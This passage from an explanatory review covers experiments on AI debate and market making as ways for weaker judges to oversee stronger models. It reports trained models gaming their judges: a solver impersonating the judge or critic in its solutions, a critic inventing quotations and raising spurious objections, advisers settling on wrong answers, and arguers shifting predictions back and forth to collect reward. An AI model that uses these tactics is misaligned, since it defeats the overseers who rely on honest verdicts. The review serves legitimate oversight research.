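In the group of 92, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among people with the false general belief, and from 61.7% to 70.2% among the rest. Rahman and colleagues had found the larger gain among people already closer to the truth. The results may differ because people change their minds more easily about supersonic aircraft than about COVID-19. People who start at 20% also have more room to improve. Neither subgroup's gain was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The people with the false belief were still wrong more often than right, and their verdicts gave the honest debater a truth advantage of −0.11, so a system trained on those verdicts alone would have learned to argue for the falsehoods.

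Carro and colleagues also had language models judge the debates, with mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed significance, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Because these models usually had the right answer before the debate, the researchers also used prompts to assign them a true or false general belief. Debate then tended to move Claude Sonnet 4's answers further in the direction they already leaned. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with the false belief instead rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The prompt told the models to answer from the assigned perspective but also to revise it if given strong reasons, so some of these differences may reflect how each model interpreted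 its instructions. Even so, the models' responses to debate were a poor guide to how people responded.

### Three judges instead of one

Theorists had suggested that juries might make debate more reliable. Carro and colleagues tested this by sorting their data into 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. The improvement after the debate was significant under both voting methods.

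Errors cancelling out can explain most of the benefit of voting. Three independent judges who are each right 58.6% of the time will reach the right majority verdict about 63% of the time. Voting helped less in groups where most members shared the false general belief. Their majority verdict was right only 41.7% of the time after the debate, or 44.4% with votes weighted by confidence.

People became more confident after discussion, but not clearly more accurate. In the group of 127, participants gave their own verdicts and then talked in small chat rooms for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their mean confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1. Among the 105 people who discussed the debate with two language models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance, and confidence again rose by about five points.

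Panels made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in that judges outvoted after the debate often gave in to the majority, and did so more often when they were right. In panels of three, outvoted judges with the true general belief gave up the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while those with the false belief adopted it 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. Yet the correct minorities had reported slightly more confidence than the incorrect ones. Forcing a panel of three to reach a consensus cut its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

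The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models. In mixed panels of seven, correct minorities gave way 11.1% of the time and incorrect ones 27.8%, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges in these panels also had different assigned demographic personas, so it's unclear from this experiment whether the models or the personas made the difference. The people in the chat rooms showed no similar effect. During discussion, six of them changed from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong.

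### When one side uses rhetorical tricks

In these experiments, both debaters had the same style instructions. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, also from October 2026, tested what happens when only one side uses manipulative rhetoric. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues built debates around four short detective stories with known solutions. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, chosen because many readers of the original puzzle had suspected that person. Each debater could see the whole story, had instructions not to invent facts, and gave three speeches. The 369 participants, who had not read the story, each judged one debate and earned an extra 50 cents for naming the culprit.

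In most of the debates, one side used one of four techniques:

- Anchoring: the debater built its later arguments around the facts it had stated first.
- Verbosity: the debater made the same case at greater length, with an extra supporting reason.
- Fallacies: the debater relied repeatedly on a faulty form of reasoning, such as a false dilemma.
- Jargon: the debater used legal or forensic terms that added nothing to the argument.

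When the first speaker used one of these techniques, 66.9% of judges sided with that speaker, compared with 49.7% when the second speaker used one. The average shift towards the side using the technique was half that gap, or 8.6 percentage points (p = 0.002, 95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Liu and colleagues applied the techniques equally often to the side accusing the culprit and the side accusing the innocent suspect, so the shift measures the techniques' advantage regardless of which side was right. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant on its own.

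The calculation assumes that a technique helps either speaker equally. But in debates without manipulation, 70.8% of judges chose the first speaker, a larger share than when the first speaker used a technique. The techniques may therefore have helped only the second speaker, though this is uncertain because the unmanipulated group had only 72 people.

Even without manipulation, judges did no better than chance, naming the culprit in 37 of those 72 cases. Across the whole experiment they were right 190 times out of 369, a truth advantage of about 0.03. A debater who switched from plain to manipulative wording gained about 0.09. On these estimates, rewarding debaters for winning would have encouraged manipulative wording more than it encouraged accusing the right person.

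Before recruiting anyone, the researchers showed each manipulated debate to six language models. They kept the debate only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and otherwise rewrote it. The 8.6 points measure the effect of wording already known to work on at least one model, which is probably larger than the effect of random jargon. But training an AI system also selects for wording that works, and it can test far more versions.

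The other feature may make debate look weaker than it is. To keep the comparison clean, the researchers rewrote only the manipulated side's speeches and left the opponent's unchanged, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or translate the jargon into plain English. Debate is supposed to protect judges through such replies, so the experiment measured how vulnerable people are to unanswered rhetoric.

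Few judges noticed the techniques, and 30% correctly identified the manipulated side when asked afterwards. Those judges had sided with it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others, but they were no better at naming the culprit (52% against 51%). This makes sense because the manipulated side was telling the truth half the time. To benefit from noticing a trick, a judge also has to work out whether the claim behind it is true. Experience of judging debates didn't make people more accurate either.

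The judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order. But each story was always debated in the same order, so the comparison is between two pairs of stories, and one pair may have been easier.

### Confidence, reasons and new questions

All these results concern judges' verdicts. Judges' understanding, which would show in their answers to new questions, is harder to measure, but the experiments offer three kinds of indirect evidence about it.

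The first is calibration, which is how well people's confidence matches their accuracy. When a well-calibrated judge is 80% confident in a verdict, it is right about 80% of the time. Trainers can use this by discarding verdicts that the judge is unsure about. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were better calibrated after debate than after consultancy, and that their verdicts after debate were more accurate however strictly the uncertain ones were filtered out. Rahman and colleagues also found better calibration with debate. In the data from Carro and colleagues, 61.3% of all verdicts after a debate were right, compared with 75.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 85. That filter kept 27.6% of the verdicts.

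In the detective debates, judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale were right less than half the time. More confident judges were also slightly more likely to have sided with the manipulated debater (p = 0.048). Confidence after a debate can therefore be a useful signal on some questions and misleading on others, and trainers who don't know the right answers may not be able to tell which questions are which.

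A judge can be well calibrated without understanding the subject. A judge who gave every verdict with 60% confidence and was right 60% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but might have learned only how reliable such debates usually are.

Liu and colleagues analysed written explanations from 242 judges. The 56 who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Nearly all of that difference came from a story about a stolen diamond necklace, where the decisive clue was a set of heel marks in the carpet. In that story, 29 of the 34 judges who cited physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who didn't. Many of those 16 had focused on a guest whose large coat pockets could easily have hidden a necklace.

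In a story about a missing quarterback, the judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest (12 right out of 19, against 31 out of 41), and in the two hardest stories hardly anyone cited any. Citing physical evidence therefore isn't a reliable sign in general that a judge is right, but the explanations can show whether a judge grasped the clue that solved a particular case. That would help a trainer separate justified verdicts from lucky ones. It would not catch all the effects of rhetoric, because judges who relied on physical evidence sided with the manipulated debater in 31 of 45 cases. The explanations were also optional and came after the verdict, so some judges may have thought of their reasons only when asked.

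Carro and colleagues came closest to testing understanding directly. They had 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer a different question on the same subject. For example, someone who had read about American policy on supersonic flight might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the original questions before the debate and 58.4% on the new questions after it.

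That result is not statistically significant (p = 1.0 after correction for the study's many comparisons). Without the correction, guessing would produce a score at least this far from 50% about one time in seven. Carro and colleagues note that 58.4% is almost the same as the 57.6% for people who answered the question they had read about, and suggest that the benefit carries over. But the confidence interval for the difference runs from −15 to +13 points, so the data are consistent with anything from complete transfer to none. If the true rate is 58.4%, it would take about 270 people, three times as many, to have a good chance of distinguishing it from guessing.

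A larger experiment of the same kind would still test only shallow understanding. The rules made each debater connect its arguments to the general belief, so the honest debater in the supersonic example explains that Concorde carried passengers from 1976. A judge can use that fact alone to reject the claim that a test flight in 2000 proved such aircraft infeasible, without learning anything about sonic booms or airline economics. A stricter test would use new questions for which both answers fit the true general belief.

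### Why the results differ

| Study | Debaters | Judge's disadvantage | Comparison | Result with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | People, one or two rounds | Lacked full access to the text | No arguments | No improvement |
| Michael and colleagues | People, as many rounds as the judge wanted | Could not see the text | 74% with consultancy | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Models optimised to persuade a judge model | Could not see the text | 60% without help | 88% |
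| Rahman and colleagues | Models | Held strong prior beliefs | Consultancy | 4–10% better |
| Carro and colleagues | Prompted models | Knew little about the subject | 48.5% before the debate | 58.6% (three groups combined) |
| Liu and colleagues | Prompted models, manipulation on one side | Had not read the story | 50% by guessing | 51% |

The two highest scores come from experiments in which the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see. Many reading-comprehension questions are answered somewhere in the passage, so an honest debater can often win by quoting the right sentence. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it has to change their minds. Kenton and colleagues also found, with model judges, that debate did not consistently beat a judge answering alone unless the debaters had such a text.

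Hiding the text from judges is not enough to make debate work. The judges of the detective debates hadn't read the story either, and they did no better than chance. The debaters could agree on the facts and still dispute what followed from them, and many people who had read the whole story had already believed the innocent suspects were guilty. Judges in the early failed experiments couldn't read the text either, but those debates were short, whereas Michael and colleagues let judges keep asking questions until they had heard enough. So the high scores may mostly reflect how well debate brings evidence to light. Overseers of advanced AI will also face questions where they have all the evidence but the reasoning is too hard to follow.

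How useful debate appears also depends on what it is compared with. Carro and colleagues compared people's answers after a debate with their own first answers, which is a fair way to tell whether the debate helped them. But five leading models, asked the same questions without any debate or assigned belief, each answered about 85% or more correctly. Someone who copied one of those models' answers would have done far better than the 58.6% that people reached after reading a debate. Debate has to prove useful on questions where nobody can safely copy the model's answer, and an experiment with models that already know the answers and have no reason to hide them can only imitate that situation.

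The experiments also differ in how skilled the dishonest side was. The dishonest debaters in the study by Michael and colleagues were people who were trying to win with a false answer and could plan how to do it. Current models have been through training that discourages lying. Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep to its general stance partly because two truthful models might otherwise have drifted towards the same position in different words. If models argue weakly for falsehoods, the honest side will win more often than it would against a system trying hard to deceive the judge.

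The experiments also put very different amounts of pressure on the judge. Carro and colleagues only prompted their debaters, and acknowledge that their results are about average claims, not the worst ones a debater could find. Khan and colleagues selected for persuasiveness on both sides and found that accuracy rose. Liu and colleagues selected for it on one side, and verdicts moved towards that side. These two findings are compatible. If both debaters write as persuasively as they can, their stylistic advantages may roughly cancel, and the honest side still has better evidence.

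This may not hold under stronger optimization. Choosing the best of several drafts can find only arguments that the model would sometimes have written anyway, but training can teach it to write new ones.

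## Training debaters against a judge

Over thousands of debates, a debater trained on the judge's verdicts can find weaknesses in the judge that nobody thought to look for, whereas a debater that is only prompted learns nothing from the verdicts. Kenton and colleagues noted in 2024 that the theoretical guarantees of debate cover only debaters that have finished training on the judge's verdicts.

Training takes far more verdicts than people could give, so in all these experiments the judge is a model, usually one weaker than the debaters. Such experiments can show whether training exploits a judge's errors and whether one set of rules protects the same judge better than another, but not which errors people make. A trick fools a model that nobody updates as readily the ten-thousandth time as the first, whereas a person might catch on, or get tired and stop checking. Carro and colleagues also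 found that models' responses to debate were a poor guide to people's.

The early work did not train debaters. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues prompted models to debate on nine tasks. On all of them, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer. When the adviser could choose its answer, judges were about as likely to believe it when it was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent made judges less likely to believe wrong choices, but also less likely to believe right ones. Letting debaters submit the most persuasive of four drafts barely changed accuracy. The researchers called this a mildly negative sign because the selection was meant to imitate training.

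In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on questions about stories that the judge could not read. Copies of a small Llama model debated each other before a more capable judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had tuned on human verdicts. The judge became 4 percentage points more accurate as the debaters improved. Training a consultant, which argues without an opponent, made it more convincing but did not make the judge more accurate. With training, the debaters came to quote almost twice as many words from the story, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves. Debaters that did well with one judge also did well with another (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation for consultants was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned the quirks of a single judge. Rebuttal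 contributed little, since judges were right 77% of the time after debates and 75% after reading two independent arguments side by side.

### A generator, a critic and a weaker judge

In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, reported a test with stronger models and no hidden text. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts supply the reward.) They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, and each debate went as follows:

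1. Alice, the generator, reasons privately and then writes a solution that ends in a final answer. Nobody tells Alice which answer to defend.
2. Bob, the critic, reads the solution, reasons privately and writes a short critique.
3. The judge, a smaller model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward, r, is the share of votes in Alice's favour. Bob's reward is 1 − r, so six votes out of eight give Alice 0.75 and Bob 0.25.

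Alice and Bob are the same model with different prompts, and training updates it in both roles at once. The judge, which stays fixed throughout, could solve about 66% of the problems itself. This was slightly more than the debating model could solve at first, but the debating model soon overtook the judge during training.

For comparison, the researchers trained a model with no critic, so the judge saw only the solution. They also trained one with an automatic answer checker in place of the judge, which gives a rough ceiling. When training with a judge, they used the known answers only afterwards, to grade the judge's verdicts.

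Their grade was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. To see why they didn't just count correct verdicts, suppose Alice gets 70 of 100 problems right. As in the earlier discussion of consultancy, *p* is the rate at which the judge accepts right answers and *f* the rate at which it accepts wrong ones.

| | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Alice's mean reward | *p* − *f* | MCC |
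|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound judge | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Judge that Alice can fool | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Judge that Bob can fool | 10 of 70 | 1 of 30 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

As with open consultancy, counting correct verdicts would hide the damage, because the judge that Alice can fool still gets 72 out of 100 right, only two more than it would by accepting everything. The MCC shows the damage, and it also falls when the critic fools the judge.

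The truth advantage, *p* − *f*, determines how much Alice gains by solving more problems. If *A* is the share of problems that Alice gets right, Alice's mean reward is *Ap* + (1 − *A*)*f*, so raising *A* by one percentage point adds (*p* − *f*)/100 to the reward. With the judge that Alice can fool, this gain is only a seventh of what it is with the sound judge, so Alice benefits more from working on persuasion than on the mathematics.

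### What the critic changed

Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. The answer checker reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the stable accuracy more important than the two extra points. Someone training a model on questions without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

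In the transcripts, the unopposed Alice earned its reward by inserting commentary into its solutions in which it posed as the judge or as Bob. About 90% of solutions contained such impersonation when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did at 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With Bob present, Alice didn't develop these habits, although it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

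A person is very unlikely to mistake a line in someone else's solution for their own verdict, so that trick is weak evidence about human judges. In a further experiment, the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems. The model trained with the answer checker did much worse on new problems than on those it had practised, while the model trained with the judge lost less of its reward. They concluded that convincing a judge generalises more easily than solving mathematics does. The judge has the same weaknesses on every problem, whereas a method for solving one problem may be useless for the next. People also carry many of their habits from one question to another, so this experiment may be more relevant to human judges.

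The size of the benefit is uncertain. The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that debate really had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison also rests on only three runs without a critic, four with a critic and one with the answer checker.

Debate training also used a quarter of the learning rate, to keep the two players stable, and only about half of each batch trained Alice. After the same number of steps, Alice had therefore changed less than the model trained without a critic. Accuracy may have lasted partly because Alice had not yet trained enough to start hacking the judge. However, matches between earlier and later versions suggest that both players had stopped improving by about 40% of the way through training. A run without a critic at the same low learning rate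 would be a cleaner test.

Two other remedies failed. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster hacking, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. Making Alice write short numbered steps, which should have made checking easier, lowered the peak, and the decline after it was steeper.

### A critic that wins by length

The successful runs limited Bob's critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for going over. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and Bob won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Accuracy also collapsed, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post that accompanied the paper.

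Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach the players to hack the judge unless the designers restrict them. But a critic limited to 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle mistake, and finding a suitable restriction takes some trial and error. Without known answers, a designer could notice that Bob was winning nearly every debate, but would find it much harder to tell whether a given limit had made the verdicts accurate again.

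Even within the limits, only some of Bob's critiques identified steps that Alice really had skipped. Others quibbled over the wording of the problem, or used bold type and capitals to insist on a catastrophic flaw. Bob's prompt described an "Honest Broker" who should confirm correct solutions. Bob often did so early in training, but rarely by the end. A different prompt, which told Bob to argue against Alice whatever the truth, led to the same behaviour, so the reward had overridden the instruction to confirm correct solutions.

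The same thing happened, with a better result, when the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. Alice complied at first, sometimes even mentioning the instruction in its solution. Training then brought accuracy back to about its usual peak, with or without a critic. Presumably it was easier to win by solving the problem than by defending a mistake. But an instruction to mislead is a mild test, and a model that had acquired that aim in earlier training might not give it up so readily.

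Brown-Cohen and Kenton allow Bob, the critic, to lie. The developers keep only Alice's first answer after training, and Bob's job is to attack that answer as strongly as possible. They compare him to a motivated defence attorney. On this view, a debate doesn't have to inform its readers as long as the verdicts train Alice to give correct answers. People would write the rules and audit the results, because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, too many for anyone to judge quickly enough. This division of labour is reasonable, but it means giving up the hope that people would learn from the debates, and a critic trained this way would be a bad guide for a person who had to rely on it.

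In a separate experiment, the researchers kept Alice fixed and used the known answers to train Bob. Bob learned to classify solutions well when rewarded for labeling them right or wrong, but made slow progress when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. Bob's difficulty was therefore in convincing the judge, whose verdicts may have been too erratic to learn from or too hard to change.

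### When accuracy rises and the judge gets worse

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic misled the judge with spurious objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In a version with extra turns, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first and condemn it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

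The formula for Alice's reward may explain why the solver kept improving while the judge deteriorated. Even a judge that rejects nearly everything, like the one in the last row of the table, is slightly more likely to accept a right solution than a wrong one. As long as *p* exceeds *f*, solving more problems correctly still raises Alice's reward. But the incentive is weak, and it would vanish or reverse on any kind of problem where the critic could make a right answer look worse than a wrong one.

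Wells and colleagues started from a model that could already solve most of their problems, and Kenton and colleagues believe this is why they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. The Google DeepMind team used harder problems and more capable models, which left room for improvement in both solving and criticising. But the DeepMind critic also dominated the game until the researchers capped its critiques, so the cap may explain as much of the difference in results as the mathematics does.

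Other protocols are not obviously safer. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou) reports misaligned incentives in a trained version of prover-estimator debate, even though the rewards matched the theory's assumptions.

### A weaker judge and one more reply

A judge too weak to solve the problems has to rely more on what the debaters tell it. To study this, Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than fifty words. They compared three arrangements: Alice alone, Alice followed by Bob, and a version in which Alice also replied to Bob's critique.

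Without a critic, Alice fooled this judge very quickly. A critic slowed the decline in the judge's MCC, and the extra reply slowed it further. With the reply, accuracy nearly matched the stronger judge's accuracy with a single critique. The reply had made no difference with the stronger judge, whose verdicts had remained accurate without it.

The transcripts are less reassuring than the curves. When Alice could not reply, Bob mostly bluffed. It invented quotations from Alice's solution or claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. When Alice could reply, it used capital letters and made accusations of its own. Still, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics in these longer debates, perhaps because the players' opposing rhetoric left little else to go on.

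### Judges that check and judges that summarise

A good objection helps only if the judge uses it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) studied this step with prompted models. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether it was right. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the solver defended its solution without a critic.

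They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to verdicts of "correct" and "incorrect", so that a judge can't do well by accepting everything. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often judges that reached the right verdict had done some of their own checking.

| Debater / judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
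|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's words as claims to check. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the critique as if it were testimony. Models found checking easier than solving in all five pairings, so that alone was not enough for debate to help.

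Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a case of each kind in *When does debate help a weak judge?* One problem asked for a tree (a branching network) with *n* points whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the solver's program rejected a request only if *s* was less than *n*. A judge with no critic tried the sample inputs, found nothing wrong and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, saw that the total must be at least 5, and rejected the program. The judge could find the error without solving the problem because the critic had given it one specific objection to check.

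In the other case, the critic correctly said that a program failed when *n* = 0. The judge drew up a table of checks, but the row for *n* = 0 relied on a special case that did not exist in the code, and the judge dismissed the objection with high confidence. Anyone who saw only the table would have thought the judge had been careful.

When debate helped, judges mainly accepted fewer wrong solutions. That rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected hardly any more correct ones. This is the valuable kind of improvement for training, because a judge that accepts a wrong solution rewards the mistake.

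Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. The two conditions also failed in the same pairings, so the experiment doesn't show whether either would be enough by itself. The pairings that benefited also contained the most capable models. The larger Qwen pair's gain shrank from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's prompt.

A bigger question is how training would affect these conditions. The critics here were free to agree, and when they erred, they mostly approved wrong solutions and seldom invented flaws. A judge could therefore learn something just from whether the critic objected. Bob's reward in the DeepMind experiment removes that signal, because a judge learns nothing from the fact that a critic objected if the critic always objects. The judge then has to rely on the content of the objection, which it will miss if it merely summarises. Elasky and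 colleagues recommend testing the critic and the judge on a sample of problems before relying on debate. If the critic is trained, that test would need to be repeated during training.

The same reasoning might explain why findings about rebuttals differ. Elasky and colleagues found that removing rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged in the pairings where debate worked, but in the DeepMind experiment, a rebuttal helped a weak judge. A rebuttal has more to correct when a trained critic fabricates quotations than when a prompted critic seldom bluffs.

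### Does the critic need training too?

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, looked for a way to imitate training with less compute. For each question, its researchers had a model write 50 solutions and 50 critiques of every solution, and a weaker judge scored each combination. This let them calculate what would happen if the solver submitted whichever of, say, ten solutions the judge scored highest, and the critic submitted the most damaging of ten critiques.

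Choosing the solutions that the judge liked best lowered accuracy on programming problems, but adding an ordinary critique reversed this. Also selecting the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference on any of the three tasks. A rebuttal raised accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. The main experiment had only 28 questions, so it could easily have missed a small benefit from a better critic.

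The DeepMind team concluded the opposite, that training both players is essential, after critics that did not learn alongside Alice did no better than no critic in their preliminary runs. The two results may be compatible, because picking the best of ten solutions gives a solver much less chance than long training to find out what a fixed critic overlooks. Arcadia Alignment's method also treats each question separately, so it can't detect a trick that works on every question, such as posing as the judge. The group acknowledges both limits.

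### Advisers that may agree, and wider gaps

Another response is to stop making the advisers compete. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) describes a protocol in which two advisers that disagree try to find the point that would settle their dispute. After each exchange, either may adopt the other's answer. The judge reads the discussion and decides. The test used 620 expert-level questions that two models had answered differently, one of them correctly.

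| Arrangement | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent arguments | 57.0% |
| Collaborative discussion | 62.1% |

The judges contributed little to that last figure. The advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and a GPT-4o mini judge adopted the agreed answer in 605 of the 607 cases the researchers counted. A judge that always copied the better adviser in each pair would have scored 64.6%. Collaboration helped the weakest judges most, while stronger ones did slightly better with debate.

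This is a sensible way to combine two honest advisers, and Jiang and colleagues say they assume honesty. They didn't train the advisers on the judge's verdicts. If someone did, and rewarded both advisers whenever the judge accepted their joint answer, neither would gain by exposing the other's mistake, and the pair could settle on whatever answer sounded best. Even without that incentive, some pairs agreed on a wrong answer after discussing it, which the researchers call an agreement trap.

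Most of the judges in these experiments were weaker than the debaters, but the gap was smaller than the one people may one day face. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how oversight changes as the gap grows. They had models of many strengths play four oversight games and fitted lines relating success in each game to general capability. They measured capability in Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess on which a side rated 400 points lower would win about one comparison in eleven.

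At that gap they estimated a success rate of 51.7% for debate, even with a chain of intermediate models sharing the oversight. In the other games, which included finding hidden flaws in code, the rate was between 9% and 14%. Debate looks far better only because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while a random player almost never wins the other games. Judges did become more accurate as their own capability rose, which gives some reason to invest in better judges. But these debaters, too, were prompted rather than trained against the judge they faced.

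## Market making: predicting what a person will come to believe

Hubinger proposed market making as a variation on debate in which one AI system predicts what a person will come to believe and another presents arguments. It aims for the opinion that no further argument would change, whereas the judge of a debate has to give a verdict once the debaters stop, even if one more argument would have reversed it.

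### The algorithm

For a yes-or-no question, the procedure in *AI safety via market making* has four steps:

1. The predictor, called M, reads the question and any arguments so far. It states a probability, pₜ, as its prediction of what the person will finally believe.
2. The arguer, called Adv, adds the argument that will move the predictor's next prediction furthest.
3. Steps 1 and 2 repeat until the predictions stop changing or the rounds run out.
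4. The person reads all the arguments and states a probability, b.

Training then reduces a loss for each system at each step:

- Predictor: −b log pₜ − (1 − b) log(1 − pₜ)
- Arguer: −|pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|

The predictor's loss is smallest when pₜ equals b. The arguer's reward is the distance by which its argument moves the prediction.

Suppose the question is whether a bridge is safe, and the person ends up at 0.7 after reading three arguments.

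| Latest argument | Prediction | Predictor's loss | Arguer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.50 | 0.69 | – |
| An inspector passed the bridge | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| A flood moved a pier after the inspection | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Engineers have since repaired the pier | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.40 |

The predictor would have done best by predicting 0.7 throughout, and training pushes it toward that. A fully trained predictor that had information about the flood and the repair would predict 0.7 at the start. It would still predict 0.7 after the argument about the inspection, because its prediction would account for the two arguments still to come. The arguer would then get no reward. At that point the developers discard the arguer and keep the predictor, which can answer questions without anyone reading the arguments.

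### Why a market

The name comes from prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay $1 if some event happens. Suppose a "yes" share costs p dollars, a "no" share costs 1 − p, and one trader can change the event's probability to q. If q is higher than p, each dollar the trader spends on "yes" shares earns (q − p)/p on average. If q is lower, each dollar spent on "no" shares earns (p − q)/(1 − p). Either way, the trader earns more by changing the probability more. For example, if a "yes" share costs 50 cents, a trader who can raise the probability to 0.9 earns an average of 80 cents per dollar spent.

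A stable price in such a market means traders have no profitable manipulation left. Hubinger replaces the event with a person's final answer and the manipulations with arguments. A stable prediction is then an estimate of what the person would believe after hearing every argument, including those nobody has made yet. This is reasonable to want because a belief that one more fact would overturn is a poor guide to action. For open questions, the predictor gives a probability for every answer the person might write. Market making should in theory take account of every answer with a convincing argument, while two debaters can present only the two most convincing answers.

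But neither loss depends on whether the bridge is safe. The only outside check on the predictor is what the person says at the end.

### Beliefs that settle in the wrong place

An argument survives this procedure if nothing said later undoes its effect on the person. Suppose a false argument raises the probability someone gives a claim from 0.2 to 0.8, and the best available correction lowers it only to 0.7. The best prediction is then 0.7, and the model will be trained to give it. Hubinger acknowledges that market making shares this weakness with debate, and hopes that letting the arguer cross-examine earlier copies of itself will help. The arguer would be rewarded as much for exposing its own lie as for telling it, and would eventually learn that lies don't affect the final answer. This works only if the person can follow the argument that exposes the lie.

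The person's belief might also never settle. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, pointed out in the comments on Hubinger's post that for every possible answer, including the true one, the arguer may be able to say something that makes the person give a different answer. The predictions would then keep changing, or the predictor would give the right answer only some of the time.

Other beliefs would settle, but too slowly for anyone to observe. One commenter asked what the predictor would do with a question like "Is liberal democracy a good idea?", put to an educated person in 1690. If beliefs about every training question settle within 20 rounds, the predictor could learn to predict what people believe after 20 rounds instead of what they would eventually believe. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, but they give different answers on the questions people would most want help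 with.

### Paying for every change of mind

The arguer can also earn reward without informing anyone, if it plans ahead. Moving the prediction from 0.5 to 0.9 in one step earns 0.4. Moving it to 0.9, down to 0.3 and back up to 0.9 earns 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.6, though the prediction ends in the same place. A predictor that foresaw the whole sequence would stay at 0.9, leaving the arguer with no reward, so the arguer would also have to make its moves hard to predict.

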